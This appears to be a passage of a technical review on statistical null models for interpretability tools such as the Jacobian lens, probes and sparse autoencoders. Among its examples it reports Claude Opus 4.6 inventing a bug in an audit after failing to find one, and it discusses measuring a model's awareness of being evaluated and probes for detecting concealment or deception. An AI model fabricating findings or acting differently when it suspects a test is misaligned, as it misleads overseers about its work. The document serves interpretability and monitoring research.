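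### Real vectors as controls

Researchers can take realistic vectors from the model instead of simulating them. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) did this for the hidden channels of an MLP. Each channel has a reader, the direction that activates it, and a writer, the vector it adds to the residual stream. In each layer, they selected a core of 16 channels whose readers and writers had the largest dot products in absolute value. They projected the core's writers onto the vocabulary, along with the writers from three sets of other channels, including one chosen for similar writer length and one chosen at random.

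In the largest model, with 405 million parameters, the core channels' top tokens had a median frequency rank of 9,249, where 1 is the most common token. The median was 11,033 for channels of similar length and 11,286 for random channels, so the core channels promote somewhat more common tokens than either control. In the smallest model, the result depends on the control. The core channels' median rank was 1,341, so their top tokens were more common than those of random channels (2,359) but less common than those of channels of similar length (891).

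Length alone can't change a ranked list, so longer writers in a trained model must tend to point in different directions from shorter ones. Choosing real vectors of similar length captures this difference, but rescaling a random vector doesn't.

The themes of the lists show the same effect. Language models sorted each list from the 405-million-parameter model by its dominant pattern. They found no dominant pattern in 36% of the core's lists, 49% of random-channel lists and 37% of lists from channels of similar length, so the core's apparent advantage almost disappears with the better control. Word fragments such as prefixes and suffixes dominated 45% of core lists and 43% of random-channel lists. The judges were not blind, because they saw the reader-writer product and each session covered only one set.

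Oh and colleagues also removed the leading directions of the unembedding matrix from each writer w before reading it out:

W(I − VVᵀ)w

The columns of V are the one, four or eight directions along which the matrix W produces the largest scores. Here w already includes the final normalisation weights. Removing these directions reduced the core's preference for common words. Removing only the first typically reduced a writer's length by no more than about 5%, but even a small component along such a direction can shift thousands of scores together. The removal shows how much of a list depends on a few dominant directions, but it is not a null, because it changes the real vector and a claim about common words may depend on those directions.

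Controls taken from real channels have meaningful content of their own, so comparing the core with them tests whether it is unusual among channels, not whether its lists have meaning. For example, if half of all writers promote a recognisable family of tokens, a writer that does so will look ordinary even though its list is meaningful.

To test a claim about how vectors are paired, researchers can keep all the real vectors and shuffle only the pairing. Oh and colleagues randomly reassigned writers to readers 999 times, each time recomputing a score that compares the layer's Jacobian with its own transpose. In every trained model, the real pairing scored higher than all 999 shuffles, while untrained models scored within the shuffled range. The null is exact for an untrained model because its readers and writers are drawn independently.

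Shuffling also separated two similar effects. In most channels the writer points against its own reader, so the MLP tends to push back against the directions that activate it. Along one direction shared by the readers, about 60% of this push remained after shuffling, so that part came from the two sets of vectors rather than from which writer was paired with which reader. The sum of the reader-writer dot products fell to less than 1% of its original value, so it did depend on the pairing.

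### Matching the covariance

Random vectors can be drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the activations, without carrying over the content of any particular text. Lee and Heimersheim used such draws to build realistic random directions for GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues compared the readouts of a million sparse autoencoder features with a covariance-matched random baseline, to see how many were more sharply peaked than chance. Excluding features that simply predict the next token, the share that passed a threshold for peakedness reached at most about 15%.

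The covariance to use depends on the vector being tested. If h is an activation, the random vectors should have the mean m and covariance S of the activations. If h is the difference between two independent activations, the mean cancels and the covariance is 2S. For a feature or a neuron's output weight vector, the covariance should come from other vectors of the same kind, because weight vectors may be distributed differently from activations. If the claim is about one token chosen in advance, m and S determine the distribution of its score under this null, so no simulation is necessary.

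None of the controls described so far works quite like the sixth method in the table, which has three steps.

1. Whiten: subtract m and multiply by S^(−1/2), so that the activations vary equally in all directions.
2. Rotate: multiply by a random rotation Q.
3. Recolour: multiply by S^(1/2) and add m back, which restores the original mean and covariance.

If m and S are the mean and covariance of a sample, applying the same Q to every vector in the sample preserves both exactly. The whitened vectors have covariance I, which rotation leaves unchanged, so the result has covariance S^(1/2) Q I Qᵀ S^(1/2) = S.

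For a single vector, the method adds little to a Gaussian draw. It picks a random direction in whitened space and keeps h's whitened distance from the mean. In 4,096 dimensions, the whitened length of a Gaussian draw is nearly always between 62 and 66, so the two methods differ noticeably only if h is unusually close to or far from the mean.

The method is more useful for a group of vectors. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the middle layers, the top lens token at one position often stays on top at nearby positions, more than it would if the positions were shuffled. But neighbouring activations resemble each other, so almost any fixed readout would show some persistence. Applying the same rotation Q to every activation in a text preserves their whitened similarities but changes which tokens they align with, much as a spin test moves a whole brain map at once. If the top token also persisted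 across positions after the rotation, persistence would be little evidence about the particular words the lens returns.

Whitening magnifies errors in the directions with the least variance. Suppose the true variances are all 1 and researchers estimate S from 10,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates. The estimated variances will range from about 0.13 to 2.7. A new activation outside the sample will then appear about 30% too far from the mean, and every null vector made from it will have the same error. Using 100,000 activations reduces the error to about 2%. Researchers can also add a small constant to the variances, or include h in the sample.

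The vector's actual length can also change. For example, an activation might lie 5 units from the mean along a direction with a standard deviation of 1. Whitening leaves this deviation at 5, a quarter turn moves it to a direction with a standard deviation of 10, and recolouring stretches it to 50. The final normalisation removes overall length, but the mean m now makes up a much smaller share of the vector, so the tokens it favours will rank lower. To limit this, researchers can normalise the activations before estimating m and S, and again after recolouring.

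Rotation also destroys sparse structure. If an activation consists of a few strongly active features, a random Q spreads them over thousands of directions, and the null readouts will be less peaked than real ones. Almost any real activation could then pass a test of peakedness, whatever its content. Real activations from unrelated text are a better control for such a test.

A more cautious version rotates h − m only within groups of directions that have similar variance, as eigenmode rotation does for brain maps. This needs no whitening and preserves both the length of h − m and the share of it in each group, but it allows a narrower range of null vectors. If one direction has far more variance than any other, it forms its own group, and the only possible change there is to reverse the sign of the component of h − m along it. Half the null vectors will then have exactly the same component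 along that direction as h.

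## Nulls that change the input

Researchers can change only the content of the input by running the model on other text and reading out the activations, rather than simulating vectors. These activations keep nearly all of the layer's geometry, including what Gaussian draws lose, and they go through the same lens with the same offsets and hub tokens.

A null that changes the input tests whether the readout depends on the content that was changed. Suppose "fake" ranks 40th at one position in a safety evaluation. If it ranks 40th or better at the same position in 5 of 999 other texts, the p-value is 6/1,000, or 0.006. A long token vector for "fake" can't explain the result, because the vector is the same length in every comparison.

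The result still leaves open which part of the content matters. A safety evaluation may differ from other texts in format, length and topic, and any of these could raise "fake". Stricter nulls keep more of them fixed. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, for example, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a message from a user who had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. At the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", the readout included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". To support the claim that Claude had judged the dose to be dangerous, one could use any of these comparisons, listed roughly from loosest to strictest:

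| Comparison | Example | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated prompts | Passages of web text | Medicine, pain, the chat format |
| Shuffled positions | Other words in the same message | Some words attract such readouts more than others |
| Matched topic and length | Another message about taking a painkiller | Any detail that differs |
| Minimal pair | The same message with 1,000 mg | The number itself |
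| Concept without the condition | A safe dose in a message that also contains the word "dangerous" | Differences in wording |

### Unrelated prompts

Even among unrelated prompts, the choice of comparison can change the result. Gurnee and colleagues scored Claude Opus 4.6 for evaluation awareness by taking the average log-probability that the lens assigned to "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracting the average for 100 unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar". Of 16 sets of evaluations, twelve scored higher than ordinary coding sessions with Claude inside Anthropic, but only ten scored higher than ordinary chat conversations there.

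Subtracting the unrelated words cancels anything that raises or lowers all log-probabilities together, but not the effect of topic. Gurnee and colleagues point out that "fictional" might also appear when a real conversation is about works of fiction.

### Shuffled positions

If the claim is about how a readout changes over the course of a text, the null should scramble the order. Gurnee and colleagues used this null to show that the top lens token persists across nearby positions in the middle layers. Persistence was close to the shuffled rate in the early layers and moved back toward it in the last few, where the lens mostly returns the next token.

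Shuffling accounts for hub tokens. If one token ranks first at 30% of positions, two positions picked at random both have it first 9% of the time, whatever the text is about. The shuffled rate includes this 9%, so a hub token can't produce an apparent excess over that rate just by being common.

Whether the shuffle mixes documents also matters. Suppose "food" is the top token at 40% of positions in one document and never in another of the same length. Two random positions in the same document then both have "food" on top 8% of the time on average. If the shuffle mixes the two documents, the rate falls to 4%. The readout would appear to persist twice as much as chance predicts, even if "food" were scattered at random through the first document. That would be evidence that documents have topics, but not that the model carries a concept from one word to the next.

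Other claims link a readout to a particular moment. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to invent one, and "panic" appeared in the readout at the comma where its plan changed. The natural comparison is with other commas in the transcript, since punctuation often has different readouts from ordinary words. For example, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to describe activations in short phrases. At most positions the phrases continued the text, but at full stops and line breaks they often commented on the situation.

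With many such moments, shuffling individual positions would make the null too narrow, just as it does for smooth brain maps. Sliding the whole sequence of scores along the transcript by a random distance, wrapping around at the end, gives a better null. This preserves how long high scores last but breaks their link with the events. If a high score typically lasts 50 tokens, a transcript of 1,000 tokens has only about 20 clearly different placements, so a single event can't give a p-value much below 0.05.

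Gurnee and colleagues used another kind of mismatch to test whether two mental tasks compete. Claude copied a sentence while concentrating on two things. When both were concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, and one appeared in the top ten at a given token, the other also appeared there 46% of the time. For a concept and an arithmetic answer, the figure was 9%. The control took the second task's readout from a different prompt, in which Claude had only that mental task. The control figures were 53% for two concepts and 29% for a concept and an arithmetic answer.

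Claude copied the same sentence each time, so the control accounts for some words attracting more of these readouts than others. But it also changes the number of tasks. The arithmetic answer reached the top five at some point in 95% of trials when arithmetic was the only task, and in 72% when there were two tasks. If the answer's presence at individual tokens fell in proportion, the control figure would drop from 29% to about 22%. This is still well above 9%, so the exclusion is probably real but smaller than it looks. Taking the second readout from another two-task prompt would have avoided the problem.

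### Matched prompts and minimal pairs

Gurnee and colleagues matched prompts for topic by rewriting evaluations to look like real use while keeping the underlying task. The evaluation-awareness score fell in all 11 sets they tested, and the drop was statistically significant in eight. If rewriting had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all 11 would fall only once in 2,048 times. Topic can't easily explain the drop, but wording might, because deleting words associated with tests could lower the score without changing whether Claude recognises the test.

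A minimal pair changes the input as little as possible. When the user in the Tylenol message had taken 1,000 mg, a standard dose, the readout at the same word was "safely", "safe" and "maximum". Both messages mention medicine and pain and use the chat format, so these can't explain the difference. The number itself could explain it, if large or unusual quantities tend to bring up words of warning. A second pair with the same numbers but no danger, such as walking 1,000 or 8,000 steps, would show how much of the change comes from the number alone.

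A single pair can only illustrate an effect. With several pairs, researchers can compute a p-value by randomly swapping the two readouts within each pair. This is valid because the readouts are exchangeable if the changed detail makes no difference. Ten pairs have 1,024 possible arrangements, so the smallest one-sided p-value is about 0.001.

Researchers can also keep a passage fixed and change the text before it. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude for either the next word of a passage or that word's part of speech, with the question placed before the passage. Claude's next word was an adjective, as the grammar required, but adjective-related tokens appeared in the readouts of the passage only when the question asked for the part of speech. Examples with tense, dialect, register, number and tone gave similar results.

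This design holds constant every token where the lens was applied, but the second question introduces grammar, which might make "noun" and "verb" more prominent in the readout as well as "adjective". To separate this from an effect of the passage, one could add a second passage that calls for a noun, ask the same question about both, and check whether "adjective" leads for the first passage and "noun" for the second.

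### When mentioning the concept is enough

The strictest comparison proved important in the directed-attention test, the source of the citrus example. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a member of a category, work out a sum, or count the characters in a line while it copied or read unrelated text. The target almost never appeared in the readout without an instruction, but it appeared in a substantial fraction of trials when Claude was told to focus on it. This difference appears to show decisively that Claude can direct its attention on request.

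But the prompts with no instruction also left out the target. In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues added prompts that mentioned the target without asking Claude to do anything with it. For the category and arithmetic tasks, mentioning the target put it in the readout on most trials, and the instruction to focus added only a little. Telling Claude not to think about the target put it in the readout about as often as just mentioning it. So for these two tasks, the near-zero baseline mostly shows that the readout depends on what the prompt mentions.

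The better evidence for control is that the target appeared in the readout much less often when the prompt called it irrelevant to the task than when the prompt only mentioned it. This was true of every model tested. Both prompts name the target, so mentioning it can't explain the difference. Claude therefore seems able to keep a concept out of the readout to some extent, but there is much less evidence that it can bring one in by concentrating on it.

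The results also vary with the wording of the prompt. Each condition had five to eight phrasings, and on the counting task, the precision of Claude Opus 4.5's readouts ranged from 14% to 56% depending on how the prompt asked it to focus. A permutation test of a claim about instructions in general therefore needs to shuffle whole phrasings, however many trials each one has. With five phrasings in each of two conditions, there are 252 ways to assign them to the conditions, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/252, as with the ten cards.

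A forum post, *A topic detector, not a lie detector*, ran into the same problem when it tried to detect concealment. It used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which the post assumes had been trained to follow political guidelines. It paired each of 95 sensitive questions, such as "Is Taiwan a sovereign, independent country?", with a control that had the same structure, such as the same question about Iceland. The signal was how strongly the Jacobian lens returned relevant words when the model's answer avoided the sensitive statement.

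For proper nouns, the AUC was 0.97. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen sensitive question scores higher than a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is chance. However, prompts about China unrelated to the guidelines produced 89% of the signal. The original controls matched the sentence structure but not the topic, and the lens was mostly responding to the topic. This was a small pilot with one model and one random seed, but it shows that a detector can have a near-perfect AUC without detecting what it was meant to detect.

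The strictest null sometimes has almost no examples. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude not to think about something, words beginning with "fail" appeared among the top five lens tokens in 93% of trials, and "damn" in 82%. Neither appeared when they told Claude to think about the same thing. They tentatively suggest that Claude was noticing its failure. The strictest null would be trials in which Claude received the same instruction and succeeded, but the forbidden concept surfaced in nearly every trial. The researchers acknowledge that the words could be a reaction to the instruction itself.

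Gurnee and colleagues used better controls in an experiment on preferences. They made Claude begin an answer by choosing the option it liked less, and "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout. "BUT" was much weaker when they made Claude choose its preferred option, state a false fact, or pick the wrong option for someone else. Only "BUT" was specific to Claude's own preferences, since "despite" and "although" also appeared after the false facts and the wrong choices for other people. Those two words seem to accompany mistakes in general.

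### Comparing the lens with a constant guess

A readout can also score well without using the input. Some published tests measure how highly a lens ranks a correct answer, such as the model's next token. A fixed list of tokens, ordered from most to least common, does quite well on such a test. If token frequencies follow Zipf's law, where the r-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/r, this list would give the actual next token a median rank of about 170 among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, compared with about 25,000 for a random order.

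A self-described beginner who tried to replicate the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 found how misleading this can be. The constant part of each token's score, which the Jacobian lens shares with the logit lens, correlated at 0.656 with the log of the token's frequency. At first, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2. After the author set all but the largest 1% of the entries in J to zero, the Jacobian lens ranked that token higher at 7 of the 11 layers.

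The improvement was spurious. Across 60 prompts, the reduced lens ranked only nine different tokens first, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Its top guess had become nearly constant, and it scored better because filler is often the right answer.

The original negative result is also only weak evidence against the Jacobian lens. The largest model in the replication had only 355 million parameters, and the main test was predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in Claude, their lens was worse at this than the logit lens and the tuned lens. They regard this as an advantage because they want their lens to find words that the model isn't about to say.

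Researchers can detect a lens that returns the same list for every prompt by scoring each readout against the answer to a different prompt. Such a lens will score as well with the wrong answers as with the right ones. With 60 prompts, researchers can re-pair readouts and answers at random thousands of times. Frequency bias raises both scores, so they don't need to estimate it separately.

### Comparing the lens with the text

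A lens's readout might depend on the input and still add nothing to what a person could learn by reading that input. If a transcript contains suspicious words, a readout of "fraud" may only repeat them. The suitable baseline is a classifier that gets the text but not the activations.

A forum comment under the review that Anthropic invited reports such a test, with a preregistered analysis. The test used a Jacobian lens for the open model Qwen2.5-7B to detect when a model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 on new data, and a classifier based on word counts scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance, so the test did not establish that the lens was better than counting words.

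The commenter also removed the hints and kept the labels from the hinted versions. With no hint to follow, a detector of hint-following should score 0.5. The lens scored 0.591, which the comment describes as chance, but the reported interval, from 0.532 to 0.659, excludes 0.5. Some questions may make a model more likely to follow a hint, in which case the lens could predict the labels from the question alone. The fair comparison for 0.746 is then 0.591 rather than 0.5, which leaves a smaller but still sizeable difference. These numbers are tentative because they come from a single comment about a single model, but other researchers could easily copy the design.

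Text-only baselines have also done well against methods that describe activations in sentences. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two such methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. Patchscopes inserts an activation into another prompt and has a language model continue the text. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations. The baseline gave the same language model the original text and the question, but no activations.

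| Target model | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The figures are average accuracies over six kinds of question. Li and colleagues could partly reconstruct the input text from the activations, and answering from the reconstructed text did about as well as LIT on most of the tasks, so the figures don't show that the activations lack the answers. But if the describing model can recover the text and supply the answer itself, a correct description gives no evidence about what information the target model has.

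Text-only baselines can be too strict for some claims. A model's activations are fully determined by its weights and its input, so a sufficiently capable reader might infer much of their content from the text. Such a reader would correctly guess that Claude represents "spider" when it reads about the animal that spins webs, but the lens would still provide evidence that Claude does so at a particular layer. The baseline matters most when the lens is used to discover something unknown, such as a hidden aim. Li and colleagues also created cases in which the describing model knew things that the target didn't, to separate the two models' knowledge. The describing model then tended to answer from its own knowledge.

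### Subtracting a baseline and testing against one

Many studies subtract a baseline activation before applying the lens. This changes the vector being read, but it doesn't show how often a similar readout would occur by chance. Suppose two tokens both score 3 points above their average on unrelated inputs. If the first token's score usually varies by 1 point (its standard deviation), this is a rare result, with a probability of about 0.001 under a normal distribution. If the second token's score varies by 3 points, it will do as well on about one input in six. In the notation used earlier, with m and S computed after the final normalisation, the two quantities are

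subtraction: u · (h − m)

comparison with the usual variation: u · (h − m) / √(uᵀSu)

Subtraction removes each token's average advantage, but tokens with variable scores still reach the top too often, and related tokens still arrive together.

The Activation Difference Lens shows what subtraction can achieve. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran both versions on 10,000 unrelated texts, subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens, and averaged the differences. They then read out these averages with Patchscopes. At the best position for each model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning subject.

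Here the subtraction removes what the two versions share, including most of the effect of the text. For comparison, Minder and colleagues also read out each version's average activations without subtracting. This tests whether subtraction helps, but not whether a difference between two models would produce relevant-looking tokens by chance, which can happen. They left one model out of the main token results because the many coding tokens in its first-position readouts inflated the relevance scores.

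Their test on ordinary chat training comes closer to a null. That training left little or no detectable trace, so the method doesn't find a narrow subject in every pair of models. Researchers could also mismatch the subjects, for example by asking the grader how relevant the cake model's tokens are to risky financial advice. With 33 fine-tuned models, they could repeat this for many mismatched pairs and see how often an unrelated subject scores as highly as the real one.

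Minder and colleagues used a null when they measured how the difference direction between the original and fine-tuned models affects predictions. They replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along that direction with the original model's, and its predictions on the fine-tuning data became clearly worse. For comparison, they repeated this with directions computed as the difference between the original model's activations at two random positions in chat data. They argued against using random vectors because the later layers might hardly respond to them. Across 64 of these comparison directions, the average effect was close to zero in two of the three models. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, replacing activations along almost any direction made predictions somewhat worse, but the fine-tuning direction still had a markedly larger effect.

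## Nulls that randomise the model or the probe's labels

Random directions and unrelated prompts leave the trained weights unchanged, so they can't show whether training put a piece of information in a layer. To test that, researchers repeat the whole analysis on copies of the model with random weights. These copies have the same architecture and receive the same tokens, but lack the clusters, hub tokens and dominant directions that training produced.

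Researchers can also randomise only part of the model, or keep the scale of the trained weights:

| Null model | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from before training | Architecture, starting scale of the weights | Did training contribute anything? |
| All weights redrawn at their trained scale | Architecture, mean and variance of each weight matrix | Does the arrangement of the weights matter, beyond their size? |
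| Only the layers redrawn | Trained token vectors at input and output | Did training the layers add anything to the token vectors? |
| One layer redrawn | All the other trained weights | Did training this layer matter? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Whatever the model had learned by then | Did the information appear later in training? |

Randomising only the layers' weights, while keeping the trained token vectors, is usually a more specific test than randomising the whole model. A trained model can beat a fully random one because of its token vectors alone, in which case the comparison gives no evidence about a particular layer, such as layer 12.

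A fully random model is also too weak a null for most claims about a particular readout. Even the verb list that Marks got from pure noise would look remarkable compared with readouts from a random unembedding matrix.

### What a lens returns on a random network

The residual stream starts as the input token's vector, and each random layer adds random updates to it. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, so a lens on a GPT-2 with random layers will tend to return the input token and its spelling variants.

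A rough calculation shows how long this lasts. Suppose that all token vectors have length 1 and are evenly spread, and that every update is an independent random vector of length r. After k updates, the cosine between the residual stream and the input token's vector is about

1 / √(1 + k r²)

In the largest GPT-2, a random vector's best match among the token vectors has a cosine of about 0.106. The input token should usually rank first until its cosine falls to that level, which takes nearly 90 updates if r = 1. The model has 48 layers with two updates each, so the token would rank first almost to the end. If r = 3, it would stop ranking first after about ten updates, or five layers.

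The null readout depends on the scale of the random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared a model's weights before training with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. They matched these statistics to preserve the trained scale, because scale may control how activations grow from layer to layer.

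Some models, such as Pythia, have separate matrices for input and output. If both are random, the input token is not especially likely to rank first. But as long as its vector dominates the residual stream, the readout for that token will be much the same list every time, so a researcher who finds that "run" reliably returns the same ten tokens could find that on a random network too. If both matrices keep their trained values and only the layers between them are random, the list may even make sense, since training tends to make an input token's vector favour tokens that often follow it. A middle-layer readout with the input token or a common next word at the top is therefore weak evidence that the layers have computed anything.

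If a lens is fitted to a model or measured from it, researchers have to make a new one for each random copy. The tuned lens needs a new A and b, and the Jacobian lens needs a J computed from the copy's own layers. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of random weights with the effect of using a lens made for another model.

### Sentiment, parts of speech and geography

Most of the published evidence on random networks comes from probes and sparse autoencoders rather than lenses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., released December 2025, presented at ICML 2026) gives the fullest treatment for probes. It compares probes on the real model with probes on random copies, using 20 copies in the original experiments and 100 in a later revision.

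For the sentiment test, Méloux and colleagues trained linear probes on BERT's average vectors for 1,000 sentences from IMDb film reviews. No layer of BERT significantly beat the random copies, although the trained model's advantage over them grew towards the later layers.

It may seem odd that a random network can detect sentiment at all. Let E be a random embedding matrix with one row per token, and let c hold the number of times each token occurs in a text of n tokens. The average vector is Eᵀc/n, and a probe with weights w gives it the score

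w · (Eᵀc) / n = (Ew) · c / n

Each token thus has a fixed weight, its entry in Ew, and the text's score is the average weight of its tokens. The probe is a word-counting classifier, and it can learn that "awful" indicates negative sentiment without using anything the model has learned. Random layers distort this information but don't remove it. So the experiment shows that a linear probe on averaged vectors can't easily separate what BERT has learned from what the words alone reveal, not that BERT lacks information about sentiment. Phrases such as "not bad at all", where counting words misleads, would make a better test.

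The part-of-speech experiment supported more of the original finding. Méloux and colleagues trained probes on 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a standard set of labelled news text, to predict each token's part of speech. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, as in earlier work. Against random copies, only those middle layers remained significant, and the effects were much smaller than against a baseline that always guesses the most common label. A random network still carries the identity of each word, and most words nearly always have the same part of speech. To do better, a model has to use context, for instance to tell the noun "run" from the verb.

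In the geography experiment on Pythia-160M, where the random copies kept the trained embeddings, Méloux and colleagues scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in latitude and longitude that a probe predicts for places it has not seen. The first version of the paper is inconsistent, because it gives the raw embeddings an R² of about 0.12 but describes 0.38 after the random layers as a decrease. The revision gives the embeddings an R² of about 0.45, so 0.38 at the last layer is a decrease.

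The trained model's final layers beat the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, though Méloux and colleagues describe the improvement itself as slight. The random copies share the same embeddings and probably score almost the same, so a small gain amounts to many standard deviations.

The gain is also hard to interpret. Random layers lose some of the geographical information in the embeddings, so a trained layer could beat them just by losing less. A layer that passed the embeddings along unchanged would score about 0.45 and easily beat a null centred on 0.38. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the model learns to encode space beyond what its embeddings contain. That conclusion also requires the trained layers to beat 0.45.

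### Control tasks for probes

Researchers can randomise the probe's labels instead of the model. If they shuffle part-of-speech labels freely among all the tokens in a text, "the" may be labelled a verb in one sentence and a noun in the next. In the real data it almost always has the same label, so any vector that identifies the word will beat this null. Occurrences of one word form a block and are not exchangeable with occurrences of other words.

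In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang of Stanford proposed a null that respects these blocks. In their control tasks, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. "Run" might have label 7 in every sentence and "the" label 3. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which word has which. Hewitt and Liang defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

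Suppose there are ten equally common labels, and 90% of the words in the test text also occurred in the probe's training text. A probe that memorised the label of every training word would score 91% on the control task, with 90 points from those words and one point from chance on the rest. Suppose also that a large probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 90% on the control task, while a linear probe scores 96% and 65%. The large probe is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity is only 7 points, compared with 31 for the linear probe. Most of the large probe's accuracy could come from memorising words, so the linear probe gives better evidence that parts of speech are easy to read from the vectors.

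Hewitt and Liang applied this to ELMo, a language model from 2018, and found that many commonly used probes were not very selective. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate at part-of-speech tagging than probes on its second, but considerably less selective.

Later critics pointed out that selectivity depends on the probe as much as on the vectors. A larger probe or more training text can raise accuracy on the control task and lower selectivity without any change in the vectors. A layer's selectivity can also rise because the layer has lost information. If two layers both allow 96% accuracy on parts of speech, but one no longer identifies every word clearly, that layer will do worse on the control task and so have higher selectivity. Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, since a weak probe underestimates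 the information present. In the same year, Voita and Titov proposed counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors, which gives less weight to results that require an elaborate probe.

Control tasks also don't account for the geometry of the word vectors. Random labels separate "operate" from "operates", but a real category such as "verb" usually keeps them together, so it is easier to learn when similar words have vectors that cluster. A probe may score higher on the real task than on the control task just because the real labels follow these clusters. A stricter control task would give every word in a cluster the same random label.

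The block structure matters for safety probes too. If a dataset for detecting deception has 20 scenarios, each reworded 50 times with the same label, the null should shuffle labels among the 20 scenarios rather than among the 1,000 prompts.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to inspect, so researchers often have a language model score them. The model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. It then sees passages with some tokens marked and uses the description to judge whether the right tokens are marked. The result is an AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

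Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them, then scored 100 features from each autoencoder. Features from the trained and randomised models had similar scores, and both scored far above a control in which each occurrence of a token got a new random vector, so nothing in the input was consistent.

Heap and colleagues also published results for individual features in the largest model, with two features chosen at random from each of eight layers. The 16 features from the trained model have an average score of 0.85, and the 16 from the untrained model average 0.84. In the last two of those layers, the untrained model scores higher, with 0.92 against 0.71.

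The untrained model's features score well because they are simple. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activity spreads across tokens, using an entropy that is zero when only one token activates the feature. In the trained model's examples, the average entropy rises from 0.10 in the first two layers tested to 0.52 in the last two, while in the untrained model's it falls from 0.11 to 0.07. One of the untrained model's features, at layer 28, responds only to the token "old" and scores 0.97. Each average covers only four features, so the exact values mean little, but the larger samples show the same pattern. They also support the prediction for lenses, since the input token is still easy to find near the end of a random network.

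Some of the descriptions are wrong and still score highly, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a feature's description is correct. For example, a feature in one random network responds to the fragment "cou" in words such as "couple" and the French "Découvrir". The language model described it as "Polite expressions of gratitude", and the feature scored 0.946. Perhaps the judge relied on the same fragment being marked repeatedly rather than on the description.

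Heap and colleagues found that only the trained model had autoencoder features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. They object to averages that hide this difference.

The reproducibility of features separates trained and random networks more clearly. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained autoencoders on GPT-2 and on a randomly initialised copy. The copy's features could also score highly on a similar description test, but they did not reappear when the autoencoder was retrained from a different random seed. How informative a random-network null is therefore depends on which statistic researchers compare.

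### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomised part of the autoencoder. An autoencoder's encoder decides which features are active, and its decoder adds up one direction per active feature to rebuild the original vector. One baseline fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and another did the same to the encoder's weights. A "soft-frozen" baseline let each decoder direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more.

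According to the paper's summary, the baselines match fully trained autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding a concept with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. The closest matches come mostly from the soft-frozen version. In one comparison on Gemma-2-2B, the trained autoencoder explained 85% of the variance in the activations and the soft-frozen one 79%, but the version with a fully frozen decoder explained only 58% and the one with a fully frozen encoder 60%. On fact editing, trained autoencoders scored 0.72 to 0.74 at the higher activity levels, and those with a frozen decoder 0.57 to 0.62.

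The soft-frozen baseline is only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any other direction that training moves it towards. By comparison, the cosine between two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has a standard deviation of only 0.02, so training can align a soft-frozen feature very strongly with something real. The baseline's good results show that the scores can't distinguish well-aligned directions from roughly aligned ones, but not that random directions do as well.

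The fully frozen versions are better nulls, and they scored well on one measure. When Korznikov and colleagues picked the single feature that best separated examples of a concept from other text, the frozen decoder gave an accuracy of 0.70, the same as full training. The frozen encoder gave 0.65, and guessing would give 0.50. The dictionary has 73,728 features, so some will fit a concept by chance, and picking the best one favours those chance fits.

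In a separate test, Korznikov and colleagues trained four kinds of autoencoder on artificial vectors built from 3,200 known directions, some active far more often than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all among the most frequently active. The best recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the directions that make up its data.

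### Random networks are not empty

An obvious reply to all these results is that a random network passes on real structure from its input. Heap and colleagues give a simple argument. Suppose each input is a combination of a few items from a long list:

x = Dz + noise

Suppose x is Dz plus noise, where the columns of D are the directions for the items and most entries of z are zero. A random matrix W turns x into WDz plus transformed noise, which is still a combination of the same few items, but their directions are now the columns of WD. An autoencoder that finds those items has found something true about the text, even though the network learned nothing.

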